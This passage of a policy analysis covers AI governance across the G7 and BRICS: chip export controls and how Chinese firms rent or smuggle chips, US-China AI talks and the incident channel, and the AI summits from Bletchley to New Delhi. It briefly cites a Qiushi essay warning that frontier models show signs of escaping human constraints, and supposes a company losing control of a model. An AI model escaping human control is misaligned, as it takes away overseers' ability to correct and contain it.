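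The two groups disagree about means, and the disagreement depends partly on facts. Publishing a model adds little danger if similar ones are already available, but it could add a lot if the model is the first that can help a novice build a weapon. Governments could agree in principle to decide case by case and still disagree about a model's test results.

### Who pays for capacity building

Kratsios said developing countries face two extra barriers, lack of finance and lack of technical skill. He announced programmes at several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, and at a new World Bank fund. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would also provide technical help. The American programmes are meant to help countries import American AI.

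Such help can be worth less than it appears. Suppose a government borrows $100 million that it must spend on American equipment, when equally good equipment elsewhere would have cost $80 million. It has to repay $20 million more than it needed to borrow. The condition would be harmless if the American equipment were the best value.

BRICS leaders would rather have development banks pay and governments remove barriers to technology. They can reasonably argue that rich countries should contribute if they want poor ones to test AI systems and report accidents, since both tasks require trained staff. The American approach has a practical advantage, however, because a legislature may keep funding a programme that creates sales for its own companies even after losing interest in foreign aid.

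The two sides agree that poorer countries should have more AI, but disagree about who should pay for it and whose products those countries should use. China's training centres and open models also win users for Chinese technology, so countries that import AI may have more in common with one another than with either of the large suppliers, the United States and China.

### Cases that do not fit two blocs

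Some of the record, including the sanctions on Russia and Iran, fits a division between a Western bloc and a BRICS bloc. At the Security Council in September, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Roberts and colleagues saw signs of two separate governance systems as early as 2024, because China was not in the Global Partnership on AI and no Chinese company was in the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group.

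The divide between the G7 and BRICS explains domestic regulation much less well. The EU relies on law, whereas the US government prefers voluntary arrangements with developers. Roberts and colleagues found that Britain emphasised long-term safety risks more than the EU, which concentrated on existing harms.

Brazil is closer to the EU than to some of its BRICS partners. Under its data protection law, a national authority oversees how organisations use personal data. According to Jiang, Brazil also allows data to move to and from the EU under data protection agreements. India's 2023 data protection law borrows from the EU's list of rights, although India relies more on non-binding guidance.

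Countries also align differently depending on the issue. At Evian, Modi asked that "democratic nations" have access to frontier models. That wording would exclude several of India's BRICS partners, although BRICS had called for access for all countries a year earlier. The Emirati company G42 had to remove Huawei equipment to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Just Security found that the American and Chinese action plans of 2025 were converging in three core policy areas, despite their opposing rhetoric.

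A state's place in the AI market is often a better guide to its position than its membership in the G7 or BRICS. The United States and China want to sell their technology and keep control of their own developers, while India and most European countries want reliable access to models they don't make. Grouping states by market position is imperfect too, since the United States and China disagree completely about the UN, but it shows where G7 and BRICS governments might support the same request.

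### Evidence that policies are converging

Turobov and colleagues at the University of Cambridge think the usual accounts of great-power competition obscure a lot of practical agreement. They studied 327 documents (72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20) and found that all four forums prioritized the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy. They used a language model for the initial sorting, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand.

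Turobov and colleagues' main idea is "functional equivalence", which means that different rules can do the same job. To reduce bias in AI, for example, APEC favours supervised trials, ASEAN asks for fairness safeguards when organisations deploy a system, and the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures. The researchers conclude that governments can make their systems work together without adopting identical laws. For the G7 and BRICS, this might mean that Brazil accepts a Japanese safety test because it detects the same faults as Brazil's own test.

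The study is good evidence that governments name similar problems, but weaker evidence that their policies have similar results, because official documents don't show whether bias fell. Forums that work by consensus also tend to leave out whatever their members cannot agree on, so their texts will make the governments seem to agree more than they do.

Some differences are too large for the approaches to be treated as equivalent. The African Union stresses control over data, while APEC promotes its free movement across borders. Turobov and colleagues see both as rational responses to local conditions. They may be right, but a company could be allowed to export medical records under one approach and refused under the other.

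The study also has limited relevance to frontier safety. None of its ten themes covers testing models for dangerous abilities. The latest documents date from 2024, before Trump returned to office. None comes from the G7 or BRICS, although the G20 includes every G7 state and most of the larger BRICS members. The findings support cooperation on education or bias more than cooperation on limiting the training of AI models.

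### Why cooperation fails

Roberts and colleagues are less optimistic. They call rivalry between states a "first-order" problem and weak, overlapping institutions a "second-order" one. Each makes the other worse. Institutions could help rivals communicate, but when several bodies write standards for the same thing, companies can choose whichever standard suits them. Governments and experts also disagree about which harms matter most, so even a well-run institution would lack a clear task.

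They doubt that a central body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would work, because AI changes quickly, covers many different problems and, in their view, lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. They would instead strengthen the existing network of institutions by sharing more information and aligning goals. They cite climate policy as a precedent, since it moved towards decentralised action after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed. They suggest that the OECD provide expert advice, possibly with a G20 mandate to make it more acceptable to other countries.

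Events since 2024 have supported much of Roberts and colleagues' diagnosis, as disagreement within the G7 has grown and governments have created more overlapping forums. The proposed remedy has been less successful so far. The OECD now runs the Hiroshima reporting system, but no Chinese developer has used it. This doesn't fully test the remedy, because the G20 never gave the OECD the mandate that Roberts and colleagues had in mind.

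The comparison of AI with nuclear material also looks too pessimistic about monitoring frontier models. Ordinary uses of AI are indeed hard to monitor centrally, but the largest training runs depend on TSMC's chips and on data centres that satellites can see.

The climate precedent is also weak because emissions cuts help the climate even if only half the world's countries make them. A limit on AI training that only half the frontier developers accept may fail, since one of the others could still build the model it was meant to prevent. A loose network of institutions is therefore better suited to sharing test results, where each new participant adds something, than to restraining the states at the frontier.

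## Rivalry over chips and models, and direct talks between Washington and Beijing

Any limit on frontier training depends on the United States and China, which are talking to each other while trying to hold each other back. In the same week of November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The controls affect what China can build and what Washington could offer in a negotiation. They also affect other members of the G7 and BRICS, because a country that buys American chips may have to give up Chinese equipment.

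### How the chip controls work

An export control requires a company to get its government's permission before it sells a listed product abroad. The US Commerce Department sets performance limits for AI chips, and a company needs a licence to export a chip above those limits to certain countries. Officials consider the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow them in Taiwan.

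Chinese companies have got around the controls mainly by buying chips through intermediaries in other countries or by renting chips that stay abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a company in China could rent time on a processor it could not legally buy.

American policy has changed direction several times since the controls began:

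| Date | Change | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, after Nvidia designed chips just below the first ones | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Three-tier rule for the whole world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the three-tier rule | Looser |
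| August 2025 | H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access, and for sales to five more countries | Tighter |

The Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide with its three-tier rule. The 18 close allies and partners in the top tier could buy almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other states under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could buy almost nothing. Most other countries were in the middle tier, each with a national limit equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, although approved companies could exceed it. India's public programme alone might now exceed that limit.

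All of America's G7 partners were in the top tier, and no BRICS member was. The rule would have divided the two groups more sharply than almost any other AI policy. The Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and to the diplomatic harm of treating dozens of countries as second-class. It did not replace the rule with another general one, so middle-tier countries' access depended more on what each could negotiate with Washington.

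Under the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad. Exporters also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Data-centre companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers.

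It is hard to tell how well the earlier rules worked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted, and noted that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that smuggling was taking place, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about five times the power of the AI buildings at Huawei's Horinger site. If the estimate is even roughly right, official trade figures leave out a large part of China's compute.

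Congress may tighten the rules further. After Huang's testimony, lawmakers from both parties backed a package of export-control bills that had been in preparation for months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If the bills limit the president's discretion over licences, Trump will have less to offer Xi.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

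On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

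The United States and China treat online access differently. The United States treated it as an export in June, when it cut off foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, and again in the November chip rule. Under the Chinese draft, a Brazilian bank could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet. But the developer might need Beijing's permission to let the bank run the model on its own servers, which would better protect the bank against a later cut-off.

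The draft is hard to reconcile with the BRICS leaders' call in Rio for fewer barriers to technology, but it could still be useful for safety. A government that licenses model exports can refuse to license a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. If both governments have that power, they could agree on some of the tests without creating a new authority.

### The case that controls buy time and bargaining power

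Supporters of the controls argue that they slow China down, giving American developers time to be careful. If American companies were 12 months ahead, they could spend three months testing a new model and still release it nine months before a Chinese company could match it. If they were only one month ahead, the same tests would leave them two months behind.

The gap in chips supports this argument. Huawei's small output compared with Nvidia's suggests that the controls, which also cover chipmaking equipment, have held back Chinese production. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported.

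The evidence from models is less favourable to chip controls, because the best Chinese model was close behind the best American one in early 2026. Efficient engineering and rented or smuggled chips may have helped, as may copying, which chip controls do little to stop. In a memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

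A lead also improves safety only if someone uses it for that purpose, and Trump has given little sign of wanting to. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading China and would stay ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*. Bessent sees the lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using. That is a reason to stay ahead, but it gives developers no reason to give up any of that lead to be more careful.

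The argument for bargaining is that China wants the export controls lifted and might accept limits on AI in return. China does seem to want relief: CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, from an American think tank, said in May 2026 that Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls. The two governments have also traded concessions on controls before. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China suspended new restrictions on rare earths for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to listed companies' subsidiaries.

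That exchange was about supplies, though, and neither government appears to have offered to relax a control in return for a safety commitment. Washington's policy changes also make such an offer less valuable. If China accepted a limit on training in exchange for chips, the next US administration, or the same one a few months later, might stop the sales.

### The case that controls destroy trust and speed up self-reliance

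Critics expect the controls to push China to make the chips it can no longer buy. According to Asia Times, the consensus among Chinese commentators is also that more curbs will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. There is some evidence for this. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered very few H200s, the most advanced chip China may buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. DeepSeek's plans for a large cluster of Huawei chips are further evidence.

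China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan, which set targets for domestic production, dates from 2015. Chinese commentators have a reason to call the controls futile whether or not they are, because the claim is an argument for lifting them. The effort has yet to produce many chips, and Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia if it cannot buy foreign memory. The controls have probably strengthened China's push to make its own chips but also made it less likely to succeed, at least for the next few years.

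The critics have a stronger case in the longer run. If China makes enough good chips, the United States will lose its lead and its bargaining power, and it will have fewer ways to see how much compute China has. A deal that trades chips for safety commitments is therefore worth more to Washington now than it will be later.

The effect on trust is easier to check because the two sides kept meeting. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. The head of the American delegation said at an event hosted by Brookings (2025) that the dialogue had held 11 rounds in just over five years. That period included the controls of 2022 and 2023. Brookings (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Official talks have also continued, and Trump and Xi met on the day the November rule took effect.

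Export controls could do more damage once the two sides moved from talks to inspections. An inspector who counted chips in a Chinese data centre to check a limit on training would also find any smuggled ones, so an owner who had them would reveal a breach of American law by letting the inspector in. China would probably want a promise that Washington would not use the findings to punish the company or its suppliers, and Congress would dislike giving one.

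### G42 and the Gulf deals

The Emirati AI company G42 shows how controls can determine whose equipment another country uses. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. American officials worried that G42's Chinese partners might gain access to American technology. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, it took a seat on the board, and G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. G42 also had to remove Huawei equipment, a condition backed by the American and Emirati governments, which supported an agreement on security as well.

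G42 could legally have kept its Chinese suppliers, but it could not get the best American chips in large numbers without licences, and Huawei could not supply an equivalent. The Emirates had joined BRICS only a few months earlier, but membership did not prevent an important Emirati company from choosing the United States over China.

Larger deals followed when Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week his administration withdrew the three-tier rule. The United States and the Emirates announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain announced a first order of 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

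The licence conditions are mainly meant to keep the chips away from China, and do little to make AI models safer. To help with safety as well, a licence could require the owner of a data centre to report any very large training run. A Gulf company that had already agreed to security checks would have little reason to refuse. These reports would give the United States a lot of information about other countries' AI work, so those countries might reasonably ask it to report its own.

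### Supply-chain coalitions and the countries in between

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, also includes members of both groups. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. At least two BRICS members have joined, the United Arab Emirates in January 2026 and India in February. India's motive is fairly clear, since it depends on Nvidia chips and distrusts China. One of the coalition's aims is to reduce dependence on China, so India and the Emirates now belong to a group partly directed against a fellow BRICS member.

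Joining does not guarantee access. Singapore was among the first to sign, yet it is one of the five countries for which exporters now need licences. Of the other four, Brazil and Indonesia are BRICS members, and Malaysia and Thailand are partner countries. The Commerce Department cited the risk of diversion, and the list leaves out India and South Africa, so it probably reflects where Chinese companies rent or buy chips more than a policy against BRICS. The governments affected may disagree, particularly Brazil's, since Brazil is far from the South-East Asian data centres that prompted most of the concern.

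The rule also hurts companies outside China. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at its World AI Conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times. A government can accept both Chinese training and American chips, and many will want to. G42's experience suggests that this becomes harder when a country wants the most advanced chips, because Washington then asks about the rest of its equipment.

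### Geneva and the nuclear understanding of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The first intergovernmental meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no joint statement or concrete decisions, although both governments were satisfied with the chance to exchange views, according to China-US Focus. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology, including export controls.

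The two leaders reached a narrower understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two governments had jointly ruled out a use of AI.

The promise was also easy to make. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither gave up a plan or an advantage. The understanding includes no way to check compliance, and it does not cover AI that analyses radar data or recommends targets, which could lead a human to the wrong decision in the few minutes available. It still has some value, because an officer or official who wanted to automate more of the process would now have to argue against their president's public position.

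### The Trump and Xi talks of 2025 and 2026

The official AI talks lapsed after Geneva. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, and China's account listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate, but no round of talks followed that year.

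At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals. But Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

Expectations for the Washington summit in September were modest. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told ThePrint that the results would probably be limited, but a channel for sharing observations and monitoring AI incidents would be an important start. The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI the weekend before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On the day of the main talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that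 he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026).

The summit produced the dialogue on risks and benefits and the channel for incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical; the main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and China wrote "AI". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean it is about AI more capable than people.

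Neither announcement defines an incident, and Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The channel's usefulness depends on these details. If a Chinese or American company lost control of a model for an hour and no damage resulted, its government could decide that it had nothing to report.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren had recommended a standing body to deal with such questions. They drew on an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea, and argued that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI channel could also close during a crisis, when the two governments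 would need it most.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This gives the dialogue a more definite task than the September text, which mentions only an exchange of views. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

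Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump asked for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. He also opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

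The understanding on military AI is the broadest result of the meeting and the least certain. Bessent announced this promise of human involvement on television the next day, adding that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Xinhua's report includes Xi's general remark about human control but no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the promise would work. A drone choosing its own target might not count as a major action, and a commander who approves a list of targets without reading it is technically involved. The nuclear understanding was narrower but much clearer about which decision a human had to make.

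### Shared concern and continued competition

In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

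The journal's main readers are Party officials, so the essay is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a UN speech would be. The essay also makes it safer for those officials to raise the subject, and perhaps to ask for money and staff to work on it. But China has not announced a limit on frontier training, and its companies are still building larger clusters.

In September Trump compared warnings about AI to what he calls the climate and Russia "hoaxes", and said that a country in the lead does not "open it up". Two months later he asked Xi for more cooperation on AI. He named AI alongside farm products and energy, so he may have been thinking about trade as much as safety. His administration has nevertheless agreed to a channel for incidents and expects to compare testing methods, which is more than the Biden administration got from its talks in Geneva.

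The two governments still compete more than they cooperate. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip curbs could test it. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

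Chinese experts who favour cooperation mostly have modest aims. One scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects where both countries face the same risk. That fits the record since 2024, in which the two governments have made promises that required them to give up nothing they wanted and have avoided any that would slow their own developers.

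A first warning through the incident channel would be better evidence of shared concern than another speech. But if Beijing told Washington about a serious fault in a Chinese model, neither government would have to pass the warning on to Brazil or Germany, where hospitals might be using the same model.

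## Working through the AI summits

The United States and China have also discussed AI with many other governments at four global summits. Both endorsed the declarations from Bletchley Park in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026. The whole G7 and ten of the eleven BRICS members support the New Delhi declaration, more than any earlier summit text, but its signatories promised nothing specific about severe risks. In November 2026, France won much narrower support for a more demanding text, which neither the US government nor any BRICS member has signed.

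### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as participants, including every G7 member and six of today's BRICS members: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

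The participants agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do. No later summit text with both American and Chinese support describes severe risk as clearly.

The participants made modest promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. They qualified five of their statements with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and they did not require governments to test models or companies to withhold them. They did say that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and they encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring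 and limiting dangerous abilities.

The participants welcomed policies that would help poorer countries build AI capacity and accepted that governments might classify risks differently according to national circumstances. Both points later became much more prominent.

Some of the summit's most useful results came from outside the declaration. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit and had set up its AI Safety Institute. The summit also led to a report on the state of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

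### Seoul, 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity, and the leaders described all three as related goals.

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) lists ten countries and the EU as signatories to the leaders' text. The ten countries are the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore; no BRICS member signed.

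The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a separate text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its signatories include the whole G7 and four BRICS members: India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China and Brazil, which had both endorsed the Bletchley text, did not sign.

The ministers promised to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to make their countries' safety tests compatible, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. This was the most specific promise governments made at any of the four summits. One threshold might be whether a model gives a novice enough help to make a known biological weapon. If governments agreed on that threshold and on how to test for it, a developer could not escape the safeguards by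 releasing its model in another signatory country.

They have made little visible progress. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) found no shared risk limits in the declaration that France assembled two and a half years after the ministerial statement. Yet six of the nine states that signed the declaration had taken part in the earlier statement, either directly or through the EU.

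### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. According to the UK government, they came from places including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, and agreed to take advice from governments and AI institutes when deciding which risks would be unmanageable. In this respect, the companies' agreement covered the G7 and BRICS states better than the ministers' statement, which the Chinese government did not sign.

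Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. The framework would set thresholds for severe risks and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

The large American signatories mostly kept the promise to publish. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published frameworks by the Paris summit. The frameworks are useful because outsiders can compare them and notice when a company weakens one.

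It is much harder to judge whether companies have kept the promise to stop. Each company chooses its own thresholds, does much of the testing itself and can revise its framework. If a company never reports that a model has crossed a threshold, the model may be safe, but the threshold may also be too high or the test too easy. The withdrawal of a model does not show that the system works either. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a government order, not because of its own thresholds.

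### Paris, 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair and participants from over 100 countries. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), signed at the summit, calls for widening access to AI, preventing a few companies from dominating the market, protecting workers and limiting AI's environmental effects. Like the BRICS leaders' text from Rio later that year, it covers only civilian uses of AI.

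At the summit, founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI by helping with data, computing power, auditing and finance. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency would help to run, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

The Paris summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet has one short paragraph on safety. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises more work on transparency and the reliability of information. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons or the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised nine months earlier to develop.

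Fifty-eight countries signed at first, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. They included five of the seven G7 members and six of the eleven BRICS members. South Africa signed, which it had not done at the earlier summits, but Saudi Arabia did not. The total later rose to 61 countries, according to Climate Action.

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign, ThePrint reported, but their objections differed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

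The text that the United States refused to sign contained a lot that the new administration disliked, although Vance's speech didn't explain the refusal line by line. The signatories wanted AI to be based on human rights, called for attention to gender equality, and reaffirmed their support for two UN bodies on AI. Kratsios's later remarks against "equity" and global governance suggest how unwelcome such language was in Washington.

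France probably could not have satisfied both the UK and the US with one revision. A stronger passage on security might have won over the UK, but if it had included international testing or common limits, it would have given the US another reason to refuse.

### New Delhi, 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in a developing country. The organisers divided its work into seven themes, or "chakras". Only one of these, on trustworthy AI, was mainly about risk. The others were skills, access for disadvantaged people, energy efficiency, science, the wider distribution of AI resources, and economic growth.

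On 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, as IANS reported. An Indian embassy's list of endorsements for the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The list includes the whole G7 and every BRICS member except South Africa, which was not among the three late additions either.

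The countries that signed the declaration took some care to avoid obligations. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages. Six times, the signatories only "take note" of a project, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without endorsing it. These projects include a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions.

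The declaration's passage on risk is about security, and the word "safety" appears nowhere in the text. The signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, tests and good practices. A Kenyan ministry might find a free test of a chatbot's reliability useful, but nobody has to run the test or publish the result.

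CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a commentary from a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as weak and argued that companies and governments tend to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. The group would prefer an international agency that could check whether everyone respected common red lines. India could hardly have included such an agency in the declaration without losing American support, since Kratsios rejected global governance at the summit.

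### Why both Washington and Beijing could accept the text

The New Delhi text left out almost everything in the Paris statement that was likely to trouble the Trump administration. It did not mention human rights, gender equality or the UN, and it contained no warning about market concentration. The signatories instead supported industry-led measures, policies that allow innovation, and wide adoption of AI. American companies that want to sell chips and models abroad could benefit from all three.

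China had different reasons to be comfortable with the text. The signatories promised to respect national sovereignty, supported open-source applications "where appropriate", and gave much of their attention to access for all countries. These positions are close to those China has taken in BRICS and at the UN. The text also created no inspectors and placed no limits on Chinese developers.

India seems to have settled nearly all of the declaration's text before the summit began. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version except for small corrections and the empty list of countries. Governments therefore arrived already knowing that the text was harmless to them. This is a sensible way to get signatures, but it left ministers and company heads with little to negotiate.

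### The New Delhi company commitments

Companies made two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, according to Global Government Forum, frontier developers and Indian companies will help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity by gathering evidence about how people use AI. The second concerns testing models in more languages and cultural settings.

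Testing models in more languages and gathering better evidence about jobs could both help BRICS members. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Amharic. A developer that tests only in English would miss the fault, and Ethiopia would be more exposed than the United Kingdom. Better evidence about jobs would help a labour ministry that cannot afford its own surveys.

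However, the commitments are much less demanding than those from Seoul. A company can publish usage statistics and multilingual test results without ever having to delay a model, whereas in Seoul companies said that some results would make them stop.

### Did wider agreement weaken the content?

The following count comes from the official lists. It uses today's eleven BRICS members for every summit, although BRICS had only five at the time of the Bletchley summit.

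| Text | Countries listed | G7 | BRICS | What signatories said about severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 11 | Catastrophic harm is possible; study it together |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 11 | Safety belongs with innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 11 | Develop shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 11 | Earlier summits did valuable work |
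| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | Security matters; voluntary measures can help |

The Bletchley list records who was represented at the summit, so Russia's absence from it does not show that Moscow rejected the text. The clear refusals came from the United States and the United Kingdom, which declined to sign the Paris statement.

At first sight, the table suggests that governments gained wider agreement by weakening the content. Twenty-seven countries backed the text with the most specific promise, while 87 backed the one with the vaguest. This makes sense because each additional government can ask to remove something it dislikes, and a host who wants many signatures has little reason to refuse.

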